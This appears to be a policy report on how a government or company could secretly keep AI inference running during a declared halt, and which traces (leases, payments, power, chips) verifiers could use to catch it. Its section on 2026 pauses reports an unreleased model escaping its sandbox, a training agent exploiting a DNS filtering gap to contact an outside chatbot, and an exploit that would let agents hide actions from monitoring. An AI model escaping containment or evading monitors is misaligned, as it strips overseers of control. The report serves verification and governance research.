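# How a State or Company Could Fake an AI Shutdown, and What Would Give It Away

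## What a false halt has to keep running

A halt is a declared stop to running specified AI systems. A government might declare one under a treaty, or a company might declare one after an accident. In a false halt, some of those systems keep running in secret. The operator is the state or company that claims the halt, and the verifier is whoever checks the claim, such as a rival state, a treaty body or an auditor.

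States will find it hard to agree on a halt that would be easy to fake, even if nobody ever tries to fake one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written partly at the research organization RAND, points out that states may refuse to limit their own AI development and deployment if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

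A current AI model consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Deployment is inference at scale for users, who may be paying customers, the operator's own staff or a government. Training and inference both use specialized AI chips. Because these chips differ considerably in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, each of which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A trace is any observable sign of continued operation, such as heat, power use, payments, data traffic, staff or outputs.

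### The running example

We can compare the ways of faking a halt by applying each to the same hypothetical operator, which has 100,000 H100-equivalents. The operator has reported all of these chips to the verifier, so they are declared capacity; any AI chips it has not reported are hidden capacity. At roughly 1 kW each, including each chip's share of its server, the declared chips draw about 100 MW, and more with cooling. The operator serves a single model with one trillion parameters (here, the same as weights). At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, the model takes 1,000 GB. All figures for this operator are illustrative and do not describe a real company or state.

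An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill twelve and a half of them. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so a reasonable allowance is 16 chips per running copy, or two ordinary eight-chip servers. That gives the operator room for 6,250 copies. If each copy handles 100 conversations at once, the whole service handles 625,000. The figure of 100 is an assumption, and it varies a lot with the length of the conversations.

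Suppose the operator declares a halt, switches off 99% of its chips and keeps the last 1,000. These draw 1 MW, hold 62 copies of the model and handle about 6,200 conversations at once. Such a cut would nearly put a company that depends on consumer subscriptions out of business. But the remaining capacity might be most of what matters to an intelligence service, or to a laboratory that wants its best model to keep writing code for its own engineers. A halt is hard to verify in large part because switching off 99% of the chips reduces the number of users by 99% without reducing the quality of each answer.

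### What the service needs

Whatever remains of the service needs seven things, and each of them can leave traces.

| Need | In the running example (illustrative) | Typical traces |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,000 GB, small enough for a single large storage drive | Almost none once a copy exists |
| Chips | 16 for each copy of the model | Purchase, shipping and inventory records |
| Power and cooling | About 16 kW for each copy, before cooling | Electricity use, heat, cooling equipment |
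| Network links | A few kilobytes for each written answer | Steady traffic between the site and its users |
| Staff | People to repair servers, run the software and guard the site | Knowledge of the secret, travel, payroll |
| Money | About $70 million a year for electricity at full size, $700,000 for the 1% remnant, at an assumed 8 cents per kWh | Payments to utilities, landlords and suppliers |
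| Users | Anyone from a small cleared team to the general public | Outputs, accounts, people who talk |

The weights are the hardest of these to control. An operator can let inspectors watch it erase a thousand drives, and the inspectors will still not know whether another drive holds a copy. It makes sense for a verifier to assume that the weights survive and to look for the other six.

Every route to a false halt hides some of these needs and leaves others exposed. Moving the service to a data center abroad takes the chips and power use out of the verifier's territory, but users at home then depend on an international connection. Splitting the service among many small sites makes each site's heat and power use unremarkable, but it requires more leases and more people know about it. A smaller model needs fewer chips but gives users worse answers. Front companies hide who owns, pays for or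 uses an asset, but not the heat it gives off. For each route, the verifier has to work out which needs remain exposed and whether anyone is in a position to observe them.

### Why hiding deployment differs from hiding training

Most thinking about AI verification began with training, and some of its reassuring conclusions do not carry over to inference.

To train a large model, an operator divides the training data among thousands of chips, arranged in groups. Each group uses its share of the data to calculate how the model's weights should change, and all the groups must pool their results before the next step. With one trillion weights and two bytes for each proposed change, each group has to send 2,000 GB at every step. Very fast links inside a data center can carry this. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection between two sites, one exchange would take about 27 minutes, and the exchanges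 in a run of 100,000 steps would take about five years. These figures are also illustrative, and they leave out techniques that compress the exchanges or make them less frequent, which weaken the constraint but don't remove it. A large training run therefore tends to sit in one place, or in a few places with unusually good connections, so a verifier can look for large sites.

Inference has no pooling step. Copies of the same model can answer two people's questions from different continents without exchanging any data. A 1,000-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so the 10-gigabit connection that is too slow for training could carry some 200,000 such answers every second. The 16 chips that run each copy still need fast links between them, so the smallest unit our operator can split the service into without changing the model is a pair of servers. Each pair draws about 16 kW, roughly as much as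 six electric ovens.

A training run is worth little until it is nearly finished, so an operator that hides one has to keep thousands of chips out of sight for months. An operator that hides inference has already trained its model, quite possibly in the open and before anyone proposed a halt, and needs only a pair of servers to have a working service on the first day. No realistic inspection could rule out a single pair of servers. A verifier can hope only to put a ceiling on the size of the remnant, and a detection method is more useful the lower the ceiling it supports.

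Deployment is in one respect harder to hide than training, because it has to reach users, and each user is a potential witness. An operator could hardly keep a chatbot open to the public while claiming to have switched it off, unless it passed the chatbot off as something else. A plausible false halt would therefore serve only a small group, perhaps the operator's own researchers, a ministry, or a few clients with their own reasons to keep quiet. A smaller group means fewer potential witnesses, and the operator also has fewer chips to hide.

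Training and inference also overlap more than these definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, a common way of improving a model after its initial training, the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the attempts that scored well. Making the attempts is inference, and like any other inference it can be divided into small pieces. A verifier who finds that a site is running only inference therefore cannot conclude that no training is under way.

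### Full and partial halts

A halt can mean that the chips are switched off or only that they stop doing certain things. These two kinds of halt require very different verification.

In a full power-off, the operator in the running example would cut its declared sites from 100 MW to the little that lighting and security need. Anyone with access to the electricity meter could check this without learning anything about the operator's software. If the operator kept its 1% remnant running at one of these sites, the extra 1 MW would stand out. A power-off at declared sites would not rule out hidden capacity elsewhere, and how large a hidden site can grow before someone notices it is a separate question.

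A partial halt allows the chips to do other work. An agreement might forbid the largest models but permit older ones, stop training but let existing services continue, or leave the chips free for weather forecasting and drug research. The site then still draws about 100 MW for legitimate reasons, and 1 MW of forbidden inference is hidden by normal variation in the load. The verifier therefore has to find out what the chips are computing. One way is compute accounting, which means checking that the work an operator reports adds up to what its chips could have done.

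Operators will usually prefer a partial halt, because a full power-off idles hardware worth billions of dollars and ends uses to which nobody objects. Letting some hardware keep running makes a halt acceptable to them, but it also makes a false halt easier to hide. Negotiators would have to settle that trade-off before they could settle much else.

### The pauses and agreements of 2026

The closest thing to a recent test case is a pair of voluntary pauses at OpenAI. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited, as a further reason, preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's own threshold for critical cybersecurity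 capability.

The September pause is more instructive. On 20 September an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Tool use here means operating other software, such as a search engine, as well as producing text. OpenAI made ending the pause conditional on validating that the gap was closed and carrying out further adversarial testing of the system.

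OpenAI said on 23 October that it had ended that pause and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" of its frontier models 11 days after the pause began. The word "internal" suggests that customers kept their access to released models throughout. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* likewise separates the research settings the company was repairing from those where customers use its products. In this report's terms, the September pause was a partial halt, limited to some models and some activities.

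None of these reports alleges or offers evidence that the pause was false, and none describes a way for an outsider to have checked it. OpenAI decided which models counted as its most capable and judged for itself when it had met its conditions. It announced the restart about three weeks after it happened. The delay does not make the pause false, but a verifier who relied on announcements would have believed for those three weeks that training was still paused.

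Outside evaluators had little access to AI companies at the time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published during the pause by an organization that does such testing, explains that until recently outside evaluators often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Evaluators can't tell from that access whether a company is running another model internally. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, more than six weeks after training had restarted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to embed evaluators with the same access as employees.

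An operator that halts in good faith can still be wrong about what is running on its own machines, so not every violation that a verifier finds will be a deception. The training run of 20 September, for example, should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert, Business Standard reported. On 22 October two outside groups, the evaluation nonprofit METR and Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One was an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. A verifier who works from the operator's logs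 inherits any gaps in them.

Governments have added little that would help. In late September the heads of several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from the signatory Anthropic, describes the relevant pledge as one to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has since begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This improves on testing only final versions, since people with that access might well notice a model that was supposed to be off. But the accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and what reaches the public.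 A rival government checking a halt would want compute figures before almost anything else, and Anthropic lists compute information among the things too commercially sensitive to publish, although it says it is giving evaluators deep access to its information.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a US-China AI dialogue and a line of communication for AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) states that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. The word "incident" may also need a clearer definition. One commentator quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether it would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion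 or a market crash.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement covers who makes decisions and doesn't require anyone to shut down an AI system. The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*). The verifier in the running example therefore has no counterpart yet in US-Chinese diplomacy.

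Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of twelve that includes both Chinese and Western authors. They examine how to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and discuss three complementary ways of verifying such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take further research and testing. For a halt, "We have stopped" is too vague to check, but a verifier could at least design a test for "None of the chips on this list has run this model since 1 March", which covers only the listed chips.

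Baker and colleagues give the fuller inventory of methods. They divide the task in two. The verifier has to check that declared uses of computing power are what the operator says they are, and also that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers, in hidden ones or in large scattered collections of chips. For this they propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
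- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that record such things as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The methods that depend on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, though how well a whistleblower program works depends on how many accomplices the operator needs and how loyal they are. It will likely remain possible to circumvent the chip features and monitoring devices until much more research is done. Baker and colleagues also cover only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of AI chips used for several months. The 1,000 chips our operator held back fall below that threshold.

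## Moving the service to data centers abroad

An operator that has switched off its declared chips in front of inspectors can still run the same model, with no loss of quality, on chips in another country. It has to copy the weights there, rent or buy computing power, and connect its users to the new site. But another company usually supplies the building, the power and often the chips, and that company knows it has a customer.

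### Copying the weights

The weights in the running example take up 1,000 GB, or 8,000 gigabits. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry them in a little over 13 minutes. A 1-gigabit-per-second office line needs about two and a quarter hours.

The weights would also fit in hand luggage. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025 with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of material for training a model, an average of 1.3 terabytes per drive, so any one of them could have carried our operator's weights. Running a finished model abroad requires moving only the model, which in this comparison is one-eightieth the size of the data needed to train one there.

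In many cases the operator won't have to move anything. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that running a model near its users makes responses faster. A company that serves foreign customers therefore probably has copies of its model in foreign data centers already. If the operator does transfer the model, a verifier can't count on an export license application to reveal it. The United States introduced a control on exporting certain model weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and formally removed it in November 2026.

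### Finding the chips

Suppose the operator wants to keep a tenth of its service running, which takes 10,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips would run 625 copies of the model, handle 62,500 conversations at once and draw about 10 MW before cooling. A year of continuous use is 87.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $175 million to $263 million at an assumed rent of $2 to $3 per chip-hour. Electricity for the same number of its own chips at home would cost about $7 million a year. The smaller remnant of 1,000 chips would rent for $18 million to $26 million a year. All of these figures are illustrative.

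A reported deal provides a rough check on the cost. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Shanghai startup INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia through a deal worth up to $100 million. The chips were of a newer type, each equivalent to perhaps two and a half H100s. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost somewhat under $200 million. Telepolis doesn't specify whether the $100 million was for buying the hardware or leasing it, so the comparison is good only to an order of magnitude.

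A government could easily pay such a sum, though a company that has just given up most of its revenue might struggle. For both, the harder problem is finding 10,000 idle chips. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that data-center vacancies are near zero for the third year in a row. That figure describes floor space, and no comparable figure is available for idle chips. But the Indonesian provider in the INF Tech case reportedly bought its chips only after finding the Chinese customer, which suggests that large blocks of computing power are often built to order.

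An operator that needs chips within days might have to outbid existing customers, who would notice losing their capacity. It would do better to lease them before the halt. It would have time to do this while a treaty was being negotiated, but not if a halt were declared the day after an accident. A verifier should therefore look at large leases signed in the months before an announcement as well as after it.

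In November 2026, for example, Chinese AI companies tried to reserve Nvidia capacity outside China because they expected Washington to restrict it, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity, and that other companies had contacted data-center operators. The press reported these efforts before the restriction became public.

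A company that owns a data center abroad could move the service there without renting capacity. Shah and Feldman note that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing billions of dollars in new facilities across Southeast Asia. Shipping the idle chips from home is less attractive because the verifier has a list of them and would find the racks empty.

### Connecting the users

Written answers contain so little data that the network link to the home country is rarely an obstacle. Sending one 1,000-word answer a minute in each of the 62,500 conversations takes about 50 megabits per second. Distance also adds little delay, since a signal in optical fiber travels 5,000 km and back in about 50 milliseconds, while a long written answer takes seconds to produce.

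The operator loses some privacy and control, however, because every question now leaves the country. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (The Irish Times, 2025, from the Financial Times) reports that Chinese technology companies are not allowed to move private data abroad, so some customized training stays in China. A state could waive such a rule for its own fake shutdown, but an intelligence service might still refuse to send its questions to a data center abroad.

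An operator would have good reasons not to move its best model into someone else's data center abroad, since it would risk exposing the false halt and losing the model's weights. Brookings points out that a host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. Shah and Feldman warn that in a shared data center, where companies rent racks on the same floor, a technician or another tenant could plant surveillance equipment near a model or swap in altered parts. They are worried about Chinese spying on American companies, but a verifier's intelligence service could exploit the same weakness.

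### What the export-control cases show

The closest documented parallel is the use of foreign data centers by Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's most advanced chips at home, although these companies were not pretending to have stopped anything.

In March 2025, engineers flew to a data center in Malaysia where their employer had rented about 300 servers. Shilov estimates in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country* that the servers contained at most 2,400 AI chips, and adds that the arrangement broke no local law. The practice had spread to some of China's largest companies by November 2025, when two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centers across Southeast Asia, typically leased from non-Chinese owners. Offshore training had risen steadily since April, when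 the US restricted sales of a chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

A year later, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in the state of Johor, according to Tan (2026) in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

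Moving the service abroad is therefore technically feasible at a useful scale. The 2,400 chips in Malaysia, if they were all H100s, would run 150 copies of our operator's model. Most of these cases involved training, which is more demanding than inference, so inference should be easier to move.

The cases are a poorer guide to how likely detection is. Companies that believed their leases were legal had little reason to hide them, and an operator faking a halt would be far more careful. We also know only about the arrangements that came to light. A newspaper reported the hard-drive trip about three months after it happened, but nobody knows how many similar trips went unreported.

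Even a strong suspicion can take years to settle. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore-based parent of Speedmatrix, in 2024 for possible export violations. The department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later, according to a government statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). In November 2026 officials were still arguing over whether Commerce had acted too slowly. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips and says it has cooperated with US inspections. A verifier who needs two years to reach a finding would be too late to help enforce a six-month halt.

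### The law on remote access and customer identification

Until November 2026, the United States controlled the sale of advanced chips but largely let companies rent out their computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the November change a significant policy shift.

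The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a license to supply controlled chips to any data center, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. The limit corresponds to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would run 46 copies of our operator's model. If the operator were Chinese and rented US-controlled chips, even its remnant of 1,000 chips would exceed the limit.

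Several details of the rule would suit a halt agreement. It covers access through an intermediary, and it can apply to chips already installed if the data center starts serving a restricted customer, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Exporters must keep records of how the data center checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That presumption gives the chip supplier a commercial reason to ask questions that a foreign verifier might have no right to ask. Data centers already serving restricted customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license.

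The rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share work and resources as a single pool. That definition suits training better than inference, because copies of a model run independently during inference. A halt agreement would work better if it counted all the computing power one customer uses, wherever the sites are and whether or not they are linked.

The rule has a more basic limit as a tool for checking a halt, because it depends on who the customer is and how much computing power they get, regardless of which model they run. A Chinese company with a license could run a halted model without breaking export law. An American company that moved its halted model to Malaysia would not be a restricted customer. BIS requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts recipients with a US parent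 if the supplier files monthly reports on quantities and end users. Those reports would give Washington useful records about an American false halt, but a Chinese verifier would have no access to them.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it, partly because the agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would grant such authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it when the rule appeared. Shah and Feldman report that a separate 2024 proposal to make US cloud providers verify who uses their servers to train AI models is effectively dead. A data center in Johor may therefore now face closer questions about its customers than one in Virginia.

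Nvidia itself will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports. It will also require some cloud providers outside the United States to use software that tracks where its chips are, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Location tracking helps against smuggling but does little against renting, because a rented chip stays where it should be while the user is somewhere else.

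Malaysia is the best-documented host country, and its government knows little about who uses the chips. In The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that in late November 2026 his ministry had no details from data-center operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in the same article, found this understandable because no law had required operators to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. He added that owners who supply only the building and power may themselves know little about who ultimately uses the computers inside.

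The Malaysian government plans to make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import that are under US export controls. It expects to bring a data-center bill to Parliament in 2027. The chip counts would help a verifier set an upper limit on what a site could run better than electricity figures alone would. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) notes that Tom's Hardware considers it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use. The customer list is more important for verifying a halt. Johari said the ministry would collect customer information under the new requirements, but he did not say how detailed it would be.

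### Who holds the traces

Relocation produces plenty of records. The trouble for the verifier is that they are in different hands and often in different countries.

| Trace | Who holds it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rental contract and customer checks | Cloud provider, any intermediary | Which model the customer runs |
| Payments | The provider, banks in both countries | What kind of computing the money buys |
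| Chip deliveries | Manufacturer, exporter, customs | Who uses the chips remotely |
| Power use and cooling | Building owner, electricity utility | Which customer's work the chips are doing |
| Cross-border traffic | Network carriers | The content, if the operator encrypts it |
| Staff travel | Airlines, border agencies | The purpose of the trip |
| Outputs and accounts | Users, the operator's own staff | Where the chips are |

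The contract and the payments are probably the most useful evidence that a service has moved abroad. A lease on 10,000 chips is a large transaction even for a big provider, and rent of around $200 million a year has to pass through somebody's accounts. Cross-border traffic is much weaker evidence, because 50 megabits per second of encrypted data could be almost anything. Staff travel is weaker still for inference, because a rented site has its own technicians and the operator may never need to send anyone.

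Relocation may be cheap, but it risks exposure because at least one third party is likely to know something about it. The reporting on Chinese companies gives this some support, since much of it came from people inside the business. A provider that rents out thousands of chips almost certainly knows that it has a large customer. But it may not know that the customer has declared a halt on a particular model, and cloud companies don't normally inspect what their customers compute. The building's owner may know only how much power a tenant uses. These parties may have no reason to think that what they know is important, and confidentiality agreements discourage them from sharing it with one another.

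A move abroad is hardest to detect when the operator owns the foreign site, because no provider or rental contract is involved. The remaining outsiders are the utility, the network carriers, the chip supplier and the host government, and none of them would necessarily notice a switch from a permitted model to a forbidden one. A halt agreement that covers only chips on the operator's own territory would miss this case. The agreement should require the operator to declare all the computing power it owns, rents or controls anywhere in the world. An undeclared lease would then be a violation in itself, and the verifier wouldn't have to prove which model ran on the leased chips. Front companies could still hide the owner or the tenant.

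Renting abroad is quicker than building a secret data center and requires little construction or engineering. But it costs some 25 to 40 times as much as the electricity for running otherwise idle chips at home, and the operator has to find a provider with room. Neither obstacle is serious for a remnant of 1,000 chips. For the full 100,000, the rent would approach or exceed $2 billion a year, and the operator would have to find 100 MW in a market with almost no vacancies. Renting therefore suits a small, valuable service much better than a mass-market one.

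### Host states outside the agreement

Everything so far assumes that the verifier can eventually get someone in the host country to answer questions, but a government friendly to the operator can prevent that. If it has not joined the halt agreement, it has no duty to admit inspectors or hand over a provider's records, and it may forbid local companies to cooperate.

A verifier may know where a host's data centers are even if the host refuses inspection, and Brookings describes such sites as costly to conceal. But without inspections, the verifier can't rule out that the service is still running there. Suppose one such host has 200 MW of AI data centers. At 1 kW per chip, excluding cooling, they could hold 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice the operator's entire declared capacity before the halt. Most of those chips are presumably doing other work, but the verifier can't subtract that work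 without customer records, so its upper bound on the remnant rises from 1,000 chips to 200,000, however careful the inspections at home were.

The verifier still has some leverage through the supply of chips. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule and consider responding with import restrictions, tighter licensing of chip exports and a lower status in the US export-control system. Malaysia shows how such pressure might work. On 12 November 2026 Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. The US rule came out on 16 November. By 24 November he was saying that the relevant agencies were verifying the company's activities, and he referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister. The rule may have prompted this change, but press coverage and scrutiny of Nvidia were also building at the time.

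The United States holds this leverage, which works best on a country that wants more American chips and less well on one that already has enough or can buy Chinese ones. If China had to verify an American halt, it would have no comparable leverage over a country hosting American data centers. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. China would reasonably want those sites covered before it trusted an American halt, and the Gulf governments would have to consent.

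The operator also takes a risk, because a government that shelters a false halt can later reveal it or threaten to. Brookings warns more generally that host states may gain leverage over countries that depend on their data centers. That leverage is greater when the hosted service violates a treaty. The operator would have to trust the host for as long as the halt lasted, including through changes of government. This probably narrows the choice to close allies and dependent states, so a verifier could look there first.

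Negotiators can bring the main host countries into the agreement, but that means persuading governments that may have built an industry on renting data centers to foreign customers. Or they can forbid the parties to use AI computing power in any country that doesn't admit inspectors. This ban doesn't need the host's consent, and any proven use of such a site would be a violation, whatever model was running. However, it would seriously hurt companies with legitimate customers there, and the verifier would still have to find the lease.

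## Running the service in a hidden data center

An operator that doesn't want to depend on a foreign provider can run the service in its own undeclared data center. It then has no provider who might reveal the service, but it has to supply the building, steady power, cooling, undeclared chips, and staff who will keep the secret.

Suppose the operator again wants 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains a public map of large AI data centers. The map's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, construction and utility works. The hidden site's servers would draw about 10 MW, so an illustrative estimate of its cost is $380 million. That money would rent the same computing power abroad for one and a half to two years, and a site built for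 secrecy would presumably cost more. For a state, hiding the chips and the building would be harder than paying for them.

### Chips held back and chips bought later

As with a move abroad, the operator can't use its declared chips, because inspectors would notice they were gone. It needs other chips, and the verifier's chances of catching the operator depend a good deal on when the operator got them.

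An operator could hold chips back before the halt, for example by buying 110,000 and reporting 100,000. It would then not need to buy any during the halt, and the evidence would be in old records at the manufacturer, the server assembler and the customs office. If it instead bought the chips after the halt began, it would have to get them from a supply chain that the verifier might already be watching, and each delivery would be another chance to catch it.

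Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, build a general account of enforcement around this difference between existing and new chips. They start from the principle that an agreement must control any collection of chips large enough to break it. They divide that task into three sub-problems:

- preventing escape from the control regime, so that no monitored site breaks the agreement
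- preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, so that new chips go only to monitored sites
- detecting hidden capacity, so that existing chips end up in monitored sites as well

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can control a monitored site of any size by watching each chip individually and, as a last resort, cutting power to the whole building. They are also fairly confident that new chips can be controlled. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. With so few producers, tracking every chip from the factory is feasible, and in the worst case governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity.

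They worry more about hidden capacity. A smaller site is harder to tell from an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings to confuse it with. They conclude that detection is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Yet they sorted the measures in eight published proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focused mostly on sites already being monitored.

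If governments could control every new chip, the verifier would have to search for hidden capacity only once, at the start of the agreement, and the main problem would be chips held back before the halt. But the paper assumes that each country's controls work, and it doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's. A state with its own chip industry could still buy chips after the halt. A Chinese operator, for example, could buy them from Huawei, and a foreign verifier could monitor their production only with Beijing's consent.

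### How many chips could be missing

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They start with Epoch's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to a particular company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.12 million went to China, which Epoch treats as one group, and 3.36 million went to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that further work could probably trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

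The paper gives its figure in "chips", which probably means H100-equivalents. Epoch's worldwide total in January 2026 was just over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

The step from 4.5 million to one million is a judgment, since someone would still have to trace another 3.5 million, but it is plausible. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the most important untraced owners are probably "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing power. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active capacity. As an illustration, at 1.4 kW per H100, including cooling and other overhead, CoreWeave alone would account for about 600,000 H100-equivalents.

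But Epoch has no access to serial numbers, so it bases the ownership figures on financial data. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the institute infers each large company's share from Nvidia's revenue reports, analysts' estimates and the companies' own capital spending, and assigns the remainder to "Other". While reconciling these sources, it moved Amazon's and Google's shares of Nvidia's data-center revenue by a percentage point or two. One percent of the world total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice our operator's declared capacity. The totals also exclude unsold stock, and Epoch estimates smuggling into China separately.

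A more serious weakness is that a chip with a known owner can still be in a secret building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the chips, not where they are. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch had located sites holding about 3 million chips, or 15% of the world total. At least another 12.7 million had a known owner but no known address. The bound of a million therefore applies only to what an unknown owner could hide, and a known owner that lies about its inventory could in principle hide more.

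Epoch has since located far more of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists 96 sites with a total of 15.1 GW of computing equipment. On 6 November 2026, Epoch estimated its coverage at 45% of the world total, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. Probably very little of the rest is secret, because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

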